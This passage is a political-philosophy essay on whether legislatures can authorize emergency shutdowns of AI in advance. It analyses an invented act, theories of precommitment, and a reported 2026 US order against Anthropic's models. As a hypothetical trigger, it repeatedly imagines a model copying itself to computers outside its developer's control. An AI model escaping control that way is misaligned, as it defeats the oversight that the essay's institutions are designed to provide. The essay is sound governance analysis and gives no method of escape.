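# Democratic precommitment and advance authorization of emergency action on AI

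## What an advance authorization consists of

Democracies often decide in advance what their officials may do in an emergency. A legislature, or the voters in a referendum, debates a danger while it is still hypothetical and passes a law that lets certain officials take certain steps if the danger becomes real. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, some 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions, which specify who can declare an emergency, when, and with what powers. In 2026, US lawmakers proposed using the same method for artificial intelligence, where a dangerous development might leave a government only days to respond.

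Passing a law takes much longer than the time developers have to report a serious AI incident. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models gives a developer two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A bill to give the US Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems was introduced on July 23, 2026, and was still in committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). If the bill passes, its rules will not be due until 90 days later.

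Governments can act quickly without a law made for the purpose, and in June 2026 the US government did. In a letter on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes the "24-hour scramble" that preceded the letter and began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Public access to Fable 5 resumed 18 days later. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis, export-control law, was at least plausible, but he called the letter "standardless". The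 government could act quickly, but it had not publicly decided in advance when to act, on whose finding, and for how long.

### Restraint and permission

A precommitment is a decision made now that limits or directs one's own later choices. In the standard example, from Homer, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begs for release. Elster (2003), *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional view that people make such decisions while calm to prevent decisions they would make in the grip of emotion. Verbeek (2007) gives Elster's formal definition, under which an agent commits herself if she acts at time 1 so that her options at time 2 are a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had, meaning that she loses at least one option and gains none.

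An advance authorization is permission, given before an event, for named officials to take stated actions if a stated condition occurs. Unlike a restraint, it expands the officials' options. For example, a law could let a minister switch off a company's computers if the condition holds, which she had no power to do before the law passed. Such a permission suits people who expect to choose too late, whereas a restraint suits people who expect to choose badly.

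Most real arrangements combine precommitment with authorization. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) points out that Ulysses binds himself by giving his crew the power to tie and untie him. A law that empowers an official usually also restrains her, by listing what she may not do and when she must stop. Without those limits, a legislature faces the problem that the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* raises about the US presidency, which is how to supply the tools for meeting an emergency without supplying the tools for dismantling democracy.

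The legislature itself is in an odder position than Ulysses. It can usually repeal the law next week, so nothing ties it to the mast. It has settled what its answer will be and let someone else act on that answer before it can meet. (Philosophers dispute whether a whole people can bind itself in the way one man can.)

Advance consent is agreement that citizens or their representatives give before the relevant situation arises. It is intended to make the later decision legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of that word. In Max Weber's descriptive sense, a regime is legitimate if its people believe in it. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its use of power meets some standard of justification. The normative sense matters more for an emergency order, meaning a binding instruction issued under an emergency power,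 because a legitimate order gives those subject to it, such as developers, reason to accept it as rightfully made even if they think it foolish.

One explanation of why a vote held years earlier would supply such a reason draws on John Locke, who held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. John Rawls, reading Locke, distinguished "originating consent", which concerns the founding of an authority, from "joining consent", which concerns how the regime continues to perform. A vote on an emergency law looks like originating consent. Much of the difficulty with advance consent arises because nobody asks the public again on the day of the emergency. Locke also did not think consent was sufficient, since an authority that suspends natural law is illegitimate whatever people agreed to.

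Another answer does not depend on individual agreement. A separate entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a democratic conception of authority, in which an assembly has legitimate authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal in making law. On that view, a citizen who voted against the emergency law, or for a party that opposed it, still has reason to accept what officials do under it. But that reason covers only what the assembly's law actually authorizes, so the wording of the law matters a good deal.

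### Five parts, in one invented act

An advance authorization has to specify who activates an emergency measure, what it shuts off, when it is justified, how long it lasts and who checks it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want AI "kill switches" but leave the first three unclear.

Suppose a parliament passes a Training Suspension Act that lets the technology minister suspend an AI training run (the long computation that produces a model) for 30 days.

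| Part | Clause of the invented act |
|---|---|
| Trigger: the condition that must hold before anyone may use the power | A model in training, on a run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, has copied itself to a computer outside its developer's control. |
| Certifier: the person or body that decides whether the trigger has been met | The director of the national AI safety institute decides, in writing, within 72 hours of receiving a report. |
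| Permitted actions | The minister may order the developer to halt the run, keep all saved copies of the model and admit inspectors. She may not seize property or give orders to any other company. |
| Time limit | The order lapses after 30 days. Parliament may extend it for 30 days at a time, by a new vote on a new certificate. The act itself expires after five years unless parliament renews it. |
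| Review | A court hears any challenge within seven days and may lift the order. An independent inquiry reports to parliament within 90 days of the order's end. |

Parliament does not have to forecast when the trigger will be met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about "if-then commitments", in which AI developers promise particular safety measures once a model reaches a particular capability. The threshold determines who acts and how, whenever it is reached. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, which concerns US state governors, argues for objective and verifiable triggers. Under that standard, neither a spike in public anxiety nor a company's unexamined internal warning would be enough. The invented act meets the standard fairly well, because whether the model copied itself is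 a question of fact.

Someone still has to decide which case applies. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one now shouting at them. The crew's task is simple because Ulysses gave them what Kis notes were precise instructions to keep him tied until they had passed the island. The institute's director has no such landmark, and may have three days to decide with incomplete logs and a developer who denies everything.

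The act also keeps the director's finding separate from the minister's decision. Rasser argues that the law needs to treat the two separately. Without legal authority to back the evaluator, the government has to turn to emergency powers that fit the problem poorly, and without a credible evaluator, it imposes remedies that no validated finding supports. He himself proposes a 72-hour emergency review. He answers the objection that developers test their own products for months by saying that such a review only tests a specific claim against baselines the agency already holds. That seems right, provided the baselines exist. But by Rasser's account, the US body best placed to hold them, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about 30 staff and has had about $30 million in total since 2024.

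Citizens can see what they are agreeing to when an authorization lists the permitted actions. Cato wants legislatures to specify which tools fit an AI incident and to exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property. Rasser would match the remedy to the problem, from a patch with monitoring for a narrow flaw to an emergency order for an acute threat. The invented act looks crude by comparison, since the minister can only halt the run or do nothing.

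Authorizing officials to act does not make them able to act, either. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could both swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to stop an escaped AI system. Officials might not find the hardware, and on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Colgan and colleagues say existing proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a library of AI crises and tentatively judged that all but one would generally need preparation beforehand, though at most two raters scored each capability.

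The act contains two time limits. The 30-day limit ends a particular order. The five-year limit is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Without one, the act would be a standing authorization, in force until a later parliament repealed it. A sunset clause puts the burden on the power's supporters, because the power lapses if parliament does nothing. The same device can apply to a single declaration of emergency. Cato suggests that a governor's declaration should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.

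But renewal can become a formality. *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem", in which lawful emergencies continue indefinitely because the standards for renewing them are open-ended. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) called for new constitutional concepts before the next terrorist attack. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), a critical reply, summarizes his remedy as a framework statute under which each renewal needs a larger supermajority than the last. The invented act requires only a simple majority and a new certificate, so a government with a loyal majority and a compliant director could extend an order for years.

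Review comes after the order takes effect, because a hearing beforehand would use up the time that the act is meant to save. California officials proposed the same sequence in November 2026, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The delay can harm businesses, since a ruling a week later would not restore the trade they lost in the meantime. One customer of Anthropic told a court in June that losing access to the models was eroding its viability as a business. Rasser would shift some of that risk by keeping the burden of proof on the government throughout and having orders lapse if officials miss a deadline. Review also brings back something like Locke's continuing consent, because parliament and the public can then judge a real use of the power.

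### Four ways it can fail

The Training Suspension Act can fail in four ways: its trigger may not fit what happens, officials may use the power on an event it wasn't meant for, the certifier may judge incompetently or dishonestly, or officials may not use the law at all. A reader can check any real law of its kind for the same failures.

Suppose first that a model behaves perfectly in training, goes on sale, and copies itself to outside computers a month later. Parliament feared exactly this, but the act's trigger covers only models in training, so the director cannot certify and the minister cannot act. Mengesha and colleagues observe that government capabilities designed for one scenario rarely generalize well. Their example is British planning for an influenza pandemic, which did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

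Parliament could have added the words "or presents a comparable danger". The act would then have covered the escaped model, but also many other things, and citizens would have known much less about what they were consenting to. Broadening a trigger brings in more cases but makes the consent to them vaguer. Neither the objective triggers Cato calls for nor any other drafting technique removes this trade-off.

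Now suppose that criminals steal a finished model and use it to attack hospitals. The minister wants to stop all of the developer's work on that model. The company still adjusts it with new data, so she calls the adjustment a "training run" and says the stolen copy shows that the model has "copied itself". A generous reading of the words would allow this, and she may be right that the company should stop. But parliament consented to the power after debating a model that escapes by itself, and she has stretched it to cover a theft.

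Officials can easily stretch old statutes to cover AI. Cato notes that many US state emergency laws, written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and a governor could apply them to AI. The June order drew a similar complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had expanded laws on transfers of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. When officials stretch a power like this, lawyers can usually argue both sides, and the dispute tends to last longer than the emergency.

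The certifier can fail even when the trigger is well chosen. The director might mistake an engineer's routine backup for an escape, and a company could lose a month's work, or he might dismiss a real escape as a backup. He might also knowingly certify something false because the minister dislikes the company and controls his job.

These cases differ in how they affect legitimacy. Joseph Raz held, in the encyclopedia's summary, that an authority is justified when people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by using their own judgment. Such an authority can sometimes be wrong. When parliament appointed a fallible director, it accepted some honest mistakes, which the 30-day limit and the court keep from doing too much harm, but nobody accepted a corrupt certificate. A mistaken certificate and a corrupt one can look identical for weeks, which is a good reason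 to require written findings and give the director a fixed term. In June the government described a grave vulnerability, Anthropic described a handful of minor and already known ones, and Rasser could not tell whether any third party had validated the claims.

Last, officials may ignore the law and improvise. A report of an escape arrives on a Saturday, and the director wants his 72 hours. The minister asks the electricity company to cut off the data center, or her lawyers find an old building-safety statute that allows her to close the premises. She might do this because the trigger does not fit, because she wants to avoid the court and the inquiry, or because nobody in the ministry has ever practiced using the act. The limits parliament attached to the act, including the certificate, the 30 days and the report, do not apply to the power she uses instead. Parliament can approve her conduct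 afterwards, but the data center will already be shut down when its members vote.

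## Whether a people can bind itself as Ulysses did

Suppose parliament passes the Training Suspension Act and a minister uses it years later, when many of the members who voted for it have left. The old vote can make her order legitimate only if something connects the two. One suggestion is that the people bound itself, as Ulysses did, so the order is still its own decision. Political theorists have debated this comparison mostly in relation to constitutions and courts, and some of their arguments lead to different conclusions when a law gives power to an official.

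### What Ulysses had that a parliament lacks

In the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster examined how people bind themselves. Elster's more systematic *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) says they do so to protect themselves from passion, changes of preference, and time-inconsistency, which means making a plan and then preferring to drop it when the time comes. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. Patients who refuse a treatment in advance do something similar.

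Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, imagines a man who wants to lose weight and signs a paper authorizing his boss to cut his wages by 5 percent for each kilo he gains in a month. Like an advance authorization, this arrangement works by giving someone else a power, and the boss, who profits from using it, will be happy to do so.

In Kis's analysis, the Ulysses story depends on two facts. First, Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and enchanted when he begs for release, so nobody doubts which decision is really his. Second, the crew follow a precise instruction. Kis argues that Ulysses would have surrendered his autonomy if he had let them decide whether and when to untie him. Ulysses also knew the danger in advance because, as Pelc retells it, the goddess Circe had warned him before he sailed, but a parliament legislating about AI has no one who can warn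 it as reliably.

Spinoza had already applied the comparison to politics, in a passage that Elster quotes. When ministers refuse a royal command that breaks the fundamental laws, Spinoza argued, they are still obeying the king, because those laws are his permanent decrees. But a king is one man, like Ulysses, so it makes sense to ask what he really intended. It is much less clear that a people has a permanent intention that its later votes might contradict.

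### Rules that make decisions possible

Rousseau thought it absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes (1988) uses that line as the epigraph to *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, where he asks how the consent of the governed can be reconciled with a founding convention that preempts later consent. In Kis's summary, Holmes answers that individuals cannot decide anything as a body until they have settled how to decide. If the procedure were open to revision at every vote, the losers could always dispute it. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore restrict later generations but also enable them to decide as a body. According to St. John's review of Holmes's later book, *Passions and Constraint*, Holmes defends restraints on majorities on the grounds that they help democracy, whereas other liberals appeal to individual rights.

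Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher and Holmes's main critic, replied that this is not precommitment, because a community that settles on majority voting has not ruled out any particular outcome, whereas Ulysses ruled out swimming to the island.

By that standard, the central clause of the Training Suspension Act isn't a precommitment either, because it takes no option away from parliament. It settles in advance who will decide and how, which is close to what Holmes was defending. This is valuable because, as Levinson (2011) observes in *Parchment and Politics*, on some matters having a settled arrangement is more important than which arrangement it is. If a minister, a developer and an electricity company are arguing in an emergency about who can order a shutdown, almost any settled answer would help them.

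Still, Holmes's argument shows only that a people needs some way of deciding, and a country with a working parliament already has one. Giving a minister emergency power to decide instead has to be justified by the need for speed, and that justification fails whenever parliament could have met in time.

### A later majority is not under a spell

Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, denies that constitutional limits enforced by judges are a case of self-binding. According to Kis, who disagrees with him, one of Waldron's reasons is that outbreaks of mass hysteria are short, so a rule delaying legislation would deal with them while leaving the majority in charge.

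The opposite is true of emergency powers. Supporters of an authorization want to avoid delay, so parliament has to do its cooling off before the event or not at all. That is perhaps the best argument for voting early, but nothing guarantees that the earlier parliament was calm, since legislators can also write an emergency law in the week after a disaster.

Waldron's deeper objection is that citizens disagree in good faith, and keep disagreeing. Suppose the act passes by 60 percent to 40, and after an election 55 percent of the new members oppose it. Opinion has shifted, but nobody has lost their judgment as Ulysses did when he heard the Sirens, so there is no reason to call the old majority the people's true voice and the new one an aberration.

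This objection seems very strong against constitutional limits. An advance authorization is easier to defend against it, because its supporters don't have to think badly of the later majority. They can grant that the later parliament would judge as well as the one that passed the law, or better, since it would know what had actually happened. They need only argue that it could not vote in time. But they then can't claim that the earlier decision was wiser, which matters most when events differ from those the earlier parliament discussed.

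In a more ambitious reply, Kis compares procedures instead of contrasting a sane people with a mad one. If one procedure is more likely than another to reach correct decisions, people who disagree about every particular decision can still have good reason to accept the more reliable one. He calls this an epistemic asymmetry.

Kis's main example is the choice between a referendum and an elected assembly. He points out that Condorcet's theorem supports the referendum only if voters remain more likely than not to pick the better of two options as their number grows. If each voter independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority vote among three will be right 64.8 percent of the time, and among 101 about 98 percent of the time. If each voter's chance falls to 40 percent, a majority vote among 101 will be right only about 2 percent of the time. In a large electorate, a single vote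 almost never decides the outcome, so a voter has little reason to spend time on a complicated question, and ignorance can push millions of people toward the same mistake. Representatives have the time and the paid advice to do better, and their votes are more likely to affect the outcome.

The same reasoning gives some support to having a certifier. Whether a model has copied itself is a technical question, and several hundred legislators summoned in an emergency would all rely on the same briefing, so their votes would hardly be independent. The director can read the logs. But the director has no special advantage in judging whether the benefits of halting the run outweigh the harms. Kis himself says that whether judicial review delivers better decisions is ultimately an empirical question, and the same is true of relying on a certifier.

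### A rope does not judge

Waldron's other main objection is that a community that lets judges decide how to apply its principles has let someone else govern it. Ulysses's crew carry out his orders with almost no judgment of their own, but judges have to interpret abstract principles, and they reach conclusions that the people who wrote those principles might have rejected.

This objection is stronger when the law empowers an executive official. Kis notes that constitutional judges can act only when someone brings them a case, rule only on existing laws, and strike down very few. The director in the invented act is a little like them, since he waits for a report. The minister is unlike them because, once she has a certificate, she chooses whether to act, whom to order, and when to stop within the 30 days. If Ulysses would have lost his autonomy by letting the crew decide when to untie him,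 then a people that leaves such choices to a minister cannot claim that her order merely carries out its own will.

Kis accepts that judges and representatives use their own judgment, and he looks for another way to control them. An instruction like Ulysses's binds the person who receives it and tells him in advance what to do. Kis keeps the binding force but gives up the advance direction. The people can let officials decide, then remove or overrule them. Voters remove representatives at elections. A legislature can overrule a court by amending the constitution, or it can pass a revised law and make the judges reconsider the matter.

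This is the most useful idea in the debate for anyone designing an emergency power, because it treats the provisions for review as part of what makes the arrangement self-government. But Kis was writing about laws, which usually stay in force long enough for somebody to reverse them. A 30-day order may expire before any election. Control after the event works only if officials have left something to restore. That is a reason for the act to require developers to keep all saved copies of a suspended model, and never to let a minister order their deletion.

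Removal and overruling also suit different officials. Kis warns that accountability perversely makes better-informed officials responsive to less-informed voters. A director who fears for his job might certify an escape because journalists are sure there has been one. A fixed term protects him from that pressure but also prevents his quick removal, so the court has to be able to overrule him. The minister can answer to voters in the ordinary way.

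Kis assumes throughout that officials are as public-spirited as citizens. He does so to answer Waldron on Waldron's own terms, but the assumption is an unsafe basis for an emergency law. Sánchez-Cuenca describes a trade-off that arises when people commit themselves by delegating power. Giving the agent more autonomy makes the commitment more credible, but also makes the agent more likely to use the power against the people who delegated it.

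### Consent does not make every power democratic

Even a flawless vote can create an undemocratic power. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, takes up an argument from Waldron's later work that separates popular sovereignty from democracy. Popular sovereignty means that the people may choose their form of government, and democracy is one of the forms they might choose. If they vote for a dictatorship, that may be a reason to let them have one, but it doesn't make the dictatorship democratic.

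González-Ricoy thinks this holds only for political rights, such as the right to vote or freedom of the press, because they make up the form of government. Whether these rights are democratic depends on their content, regardless of how people adopted them. Other rights, such as those concerning privacy or the environment, don't make up the form of government, and whether they are democratic depends mainly on how people adopted them.

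He was writing about rights, but his distinction also helps with emergency powers. A power to suspend a training run doesn't affect elections or newspapers, so a fair vote in parliament can be nearly enough to make it democratic. But a power to postpone an election or to stop people from publishing criticism of the government would be no more democratic if the public had agreed to it years ahead, by a huge majority and after an excellent debate. Some AI powers fall between these two kinds. An order to shut down a model that millions of people use to read and write about politics might begin as a safety measure and still affect political speech.

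### Binding other people

Elster once thought that self-binding was the essence of constitution-making. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a book also called *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, with a remark that changed his mind: everyone in politics tries to bind others, never himself. Elster considers this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.

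Sánchez-Cuenca uses two examples to distinguish binding oneself from binding others. A religious government that amends the constitution to keep shops closed on Sundays gives up nothing it wanted to do. It binds shopkeepers and any later government that might have let them open. A government that amends the constitution to forbid subsidies to public enterprises does bind itself, because it would otherwise be tempted to cover the firms' losses.

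The Training Suspension Act binds developers through the power to halt a run, and it binds the government through the 30-day limit and the need for a certificate. Seip's remark counts against defending the minister's power on the ground that the people has bound itself, because most of the members of parliament who voted for that power are not the people whose computers would be shut down.

But almost every law binds others. Nobody thinks a speed limit is illegitimate because the legislators who passed it don't drive. The reason to obey it is that an assembly of equals made it, and the same reason applies to a power to halt a training run. A defender of such a power would do better to rely on this reason and use the Ulysses comparison only for the limits on that power. This won't satisfy everyone, since some of those affected may have no vote. The foreign users of Anthropic's models in June,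 for example, would not have consented through any act of Congress, however carefully debated.

Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, suggests that the whole dispute rests on the mistaken belief that a real commitment must be self-imposed. She argues that whether and how someone is committed is often outside that person's control. She may well be right about the concept, but a developer under a suspension order is more likely to ask who had the right to impose the commitment than whether there is one.

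Levinson also mentions the suspicion that a passing majority may use commitments to extend its rule over its successors. Authorizations are less suited to this than constitutional prohibitions, because they give the next government a power rather than taking one away. That government may be the other party, so legislators who expect to lose an election now and then have a selfish reason to write a narrow trigger.

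### Why anyone would keep to the limits

Elster, Holmes and Waldron mainly discuss whether political self-binding is possible in principle or legitimate. Levinson asks what would hold a people to its commitment, as the ropes held Ulysses, and why a popular president would respect a limit that blocks a war he and most of the country believe to be vitally necessary. Thomas Hobbes thought he wouldn't, since a sovereign who can repeal the law can free himself whenever it troubles him. The usual answer is that courts will enforce the limit, but Levinson replies that this leaves unexplained why people who command armies listen to judges.

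James Madison wrote to Jefferson in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government enough that they wanted to suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention before a judge), "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure." He put his hope in arrangements that would give power to people whose interests already favored the limits. For this to work, Levinson argues, the people who hold power must have incentives to respect the rules, and the arrangement that gives them power must itself be hard to overturn. He complains that Madison never explained how the US Constitution would meet either condition.

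Sánchez-Cuenca describes a numerical trigger that failed. In 1985, the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which was supposed to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic cuts whenever spending exceeded income. Congress exempted some crucial programs, applied the cuts only to huge deviations from the targets, and kept the power to change the schedule, which it used in 1987. The 1991 deficit was $265 billion.

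The grant of power in an advance authorization is easy to uphold, because officials who want to act will usually be glad of the authority. The limits are harder to uphold, since they apply just when the minister, the public and perhaps a majority in parliament would most like to be rid of them. Levinson's conditions suggest giving the job of enforcement to people who stand to gain by it. A suspended developer has an interest in going to court, and the opposition has an interest in writing the report of an inquiry. If an order lapses automatically, ending it doesn't depend on members of parliament being willing to look soft on a runaway AI, as it would if the order continued until parliament cancelled it.

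The government may also have something to lose by breaking its promise. Levinson notes that reputation and repeated dealings can sustain promises that no court enforces. Under the invented act, the institute learns of escapes partly from developers' reports. If a ministry stretched its first 30-day order into a year, developers would probably be more reluctant to report the next escape. This incentive seems real but modest, and a minister in the middle of a crisis may not consider it.

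Chafetz, in a response to Levinson, argues that interests only partly explain why people keep constitutional commitments. People may also feel a moral obligation to be ruled by what the community has decided. If so, officials and citizens are more likely to feel bound by an act they remember the country arguing about than by a clause slipped into a budget bill. That is a reason to hold the debate even if it changes no votes.

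### What repeal can answer

Seidman (2012), in *Parchment and Obligation*, a review of Levinson, concludes from the puzzle that there is no reason to think society would unravel if Americans stopped obeying commands written more than two centuries ago by people who knew nothing of their world. This is the old complaint that the past rules the present. It is weaker against an ordinary statute like the Training Suspension Act, because a later majority can repeal it.

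That answer largely meets Waldron's objection from disagreement, as long as a later majority can actually repeal the authorization. Under the US Constitution it may not be able to, because a president who wants to keep the power can veto the repeal, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

A legislature's failure to repeal an act doesn't show that its members agree with it, since they may have forgotten it exists. A sunset clause tests agreement better, because the act lapses unless a current majority votes to renew it. In a field that changes as fast as AI, even five years is a long time to leave a definition unexamined.

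Parliament's power to withdraw the minister's authority later barely weakens the objection from independent judgment, because it doesn't guide her when she decides whether to issue the order. She may have only hours between the certificate and the order, and the act exists because parliament could not meet in that time. Repeal can end an order early, but it cannot make the order the people's own decision in the way that staying tied to the mast was Ulysses's.

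Defenders of repeal tend to overlook that the simple majority that can abolish the minister's power can also abolish the certificate, the 30 days and the hearing in court, and is most likely to do so when it is frightened. Sánchez-Cuenca describes a general trade-off in which the easier a commitment is to make, the easier it is to undo. He notes that even the German constitution's list of unamendable articles rests on an article that a legislature could amend.

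One way out is to let a simple majority withdraw the power at any time while requiring more than a simple majority to loosen its limits. Ackerman's proposal that each renewal should need a larger supermajority than the last is a version of this. Waldron would presumably object that it lets a minority defeat a majority. It does, but the result is that the emergency power ends and the ordinary law returns, under which the majority can still pass any new act at the usual speed.

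## Whether consent to a rule covers cases nobody foresaw

Suppose the Training Suspension Act is still in force, unamended, when a danger appears that parliament never discussed. A small company is training a model in a run of 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The act covers only runs of more than 10²⁶, because experts at the time thought nothing smaller could produce a model able to escape. Training methods have improved since then, and this model has copied itself to computers in three countries. The director has logs that prove it, and the minister wants to halt the run.

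Whether she would be acting with the public's consent depends on whether the public consented to the words of the act, the purpose behind them, the officials who apply them, or the procedure those officials follow. In the cases parliament expected, all four lead to the same answer, so nobody has to choose between them, but here they lead to different answers.

### Why rules run out

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave two reasons why legislators can't settle every case in advance. They don't know what will happen and, partly for that reason, they haven't fully settled what they want. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The people who made it were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and decided that quiet mattered more than driving. They never weighed quiet against a child's fun in an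 electric toy car, so when a child brings one, officials have no earlier decision to discover and someone has to make a new one.

The smaller model raises both problems. Parliament didn't know that small runs would become dangerous. It also never decided how much disruption to small companies and universities it would accept to prevent an escape, since it expected the act to affect only a few rich developers.

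But the record of the debate might show that members discussed smaller runs and exempted them on purpose, to protect university research. They would then have foreseen the issue and refused to give the minister power over it. An official who wants to act has an obvious motive to treat that refusal as an oversight.

More careful drafting cannot close every gap in a rule's wording, because drafters do not know in advance where all the gaps are. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains an idea that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. A word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, such as that of "pink", which a more exact rule can fix. "Gold" seemed to have an exact definition, but that definition would not settle whether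 a substance was gold if it passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation.

"Mother" is a more practical example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The word caused little trouble until technology allowed one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. People had assumed that at least the first two roles went together. A compute threshold relies on similar assumptions. The number is precise, but suppose the small company trained its model on the output of a much larger one. The run falls under the threshold if officials count only the company's own operations, but it may not if they add the operations that went into the larger model. The drafters assumed that each model had one run of its own, so they didn't specify which operations to count.

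One criticism of Waismann in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* is that he doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The director needs to separate them because he could learn from better logs whether the model copied itself, but not whose operations to count.

Shapiro and Roberts think speakers can easily deal with a new case. They can decide it one way or the other, let the word have two uses, or coin new terms. In law this is easy only once somebody has the right to choose for everyone else.

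### Words and purposes

If the public consented only to the words, and officials count only the company's own operations, the minister has no power over the smaller run and has to ask parliament for a new law while the model spreads. H. L. A. Hart thought that freezing a rule's meaning settles future cases "in the dark", and this case is an example. But a developer can tell from the words what the state may do to it, and citizens can tell what they have agreed to.

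In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the US Supreme Court held a president to the words. During hostilities with France, as Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, tells the story, Congress had authorized the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered it to seize ships sailing to or from them, and Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish*, which was sailing from France. Congress wanted to stop trade with France, so the wider order served its purpose perfectly well. The court still held the seizure illegal, and Little had to pay damages. (US courts today sometimes demand clear authorization from Congress before they accept a far-reaching power.)

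If the public consented to the purpose, the minister can halt the run, because parliament passed the act to stop models from escaping. Its members would probably have agreed at once if asked about a case like this. But a purpose can be stated more or less broadly. Parliament may have wanted to stop large models from escaping, to stop any model from escaping, or to protect people from AI. It voted on none of these, and under the broadest the minister could halt a run because she expected the finished chatbot to give bad medical advice. US presidents stretched the purpose of the 2001 authorization of military force, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, to cover groups that Congress had not discussed.

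H. L. A. Hart offers a way to tell how far officials can safely depart from a rule's wording. He says a fixed rule works well when one feature of an event, such as killing, matters so much that few other circumstances would change our view of it. A model's escape from its developer seems to be such a feature. The number of operations is not, since parliament used it only as a stand-in for danger. A minister who departs from the number is therefore easier to defend than one who departs from the word "copied", because she is correcting a bad estimate rather than replacing parliament's decision with her own. This defense fails if members chose the number to exempt small developers.

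### Trusting the official

Perhaps the public meant to trust the director and the minister with whatever came up. Economists have studied a similar arrangement in private contracts. Oliver Hart observes that real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things", so he and Sanford Grossman came to think that a critical question was who has the right to decide about the missing things. They called this right the residual control right, and argued that owning an asset means having this right over it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, add that when one party acquires the residual rights, another loses them, and that this loss always distorts somebody's behavior.

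Under the invented act, the developer has the residual right, because it owns the computers and may do as it likes in cases the law doesn't cover. It will give more weight to its own losses than to the public's. But if parliament gave the right to the minister, developers would have less reason to invest in research that she could stop on grounds nobody can predict. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) describes how Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the same reasoning to schools, prisons and refuse collection. A government's contract with a provider can't fully specify quality, so a lot depends on who decides whether to adopt a cheaper method.

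In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2016), his Nobel lecture, Oliver Hart used the example of a coal mine with an outside investor. The manager stays in charge as long as the mine makes fixed payments. If it misses one, control shifts to the investor, who can replace the manager or sell the mine. Nobody has to list what might go wrong, since a flood, a fraud and a fall in the price of coal can all lead to a missed payment. An emergency law could likewise use a trigger that many different dangers would set off, such as a model running on computers whose owners did not permit it. That trigger would have applied to the smaller model, but it would come late, as a missed payment does, because the model would already have got out.

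Economists look for the arrangement that produces the best incentives, which is not necessarily one that people have consented to. An investor and a mine owner choose each other and agree on terms, but a developer does not choose the minister. According to the economics site VoxEU, Oliver Hart himself largely moved away from the theory because of an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Roughly, they argued that parties can write a good contract without describing events in advance if they can foresee how much they stand to gain or lose. This objection seems less damaging for AI, because legislators can hardly foresee the stakes any better than the events.

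The greater difficulty is that the act contains no sign of such trust. Under it, the director decides a question of fact and the minister chooses from a short list of orders. A parliament willing to let them handle anything would have had little reason to set a threshold.

### Agreeing to a procedure

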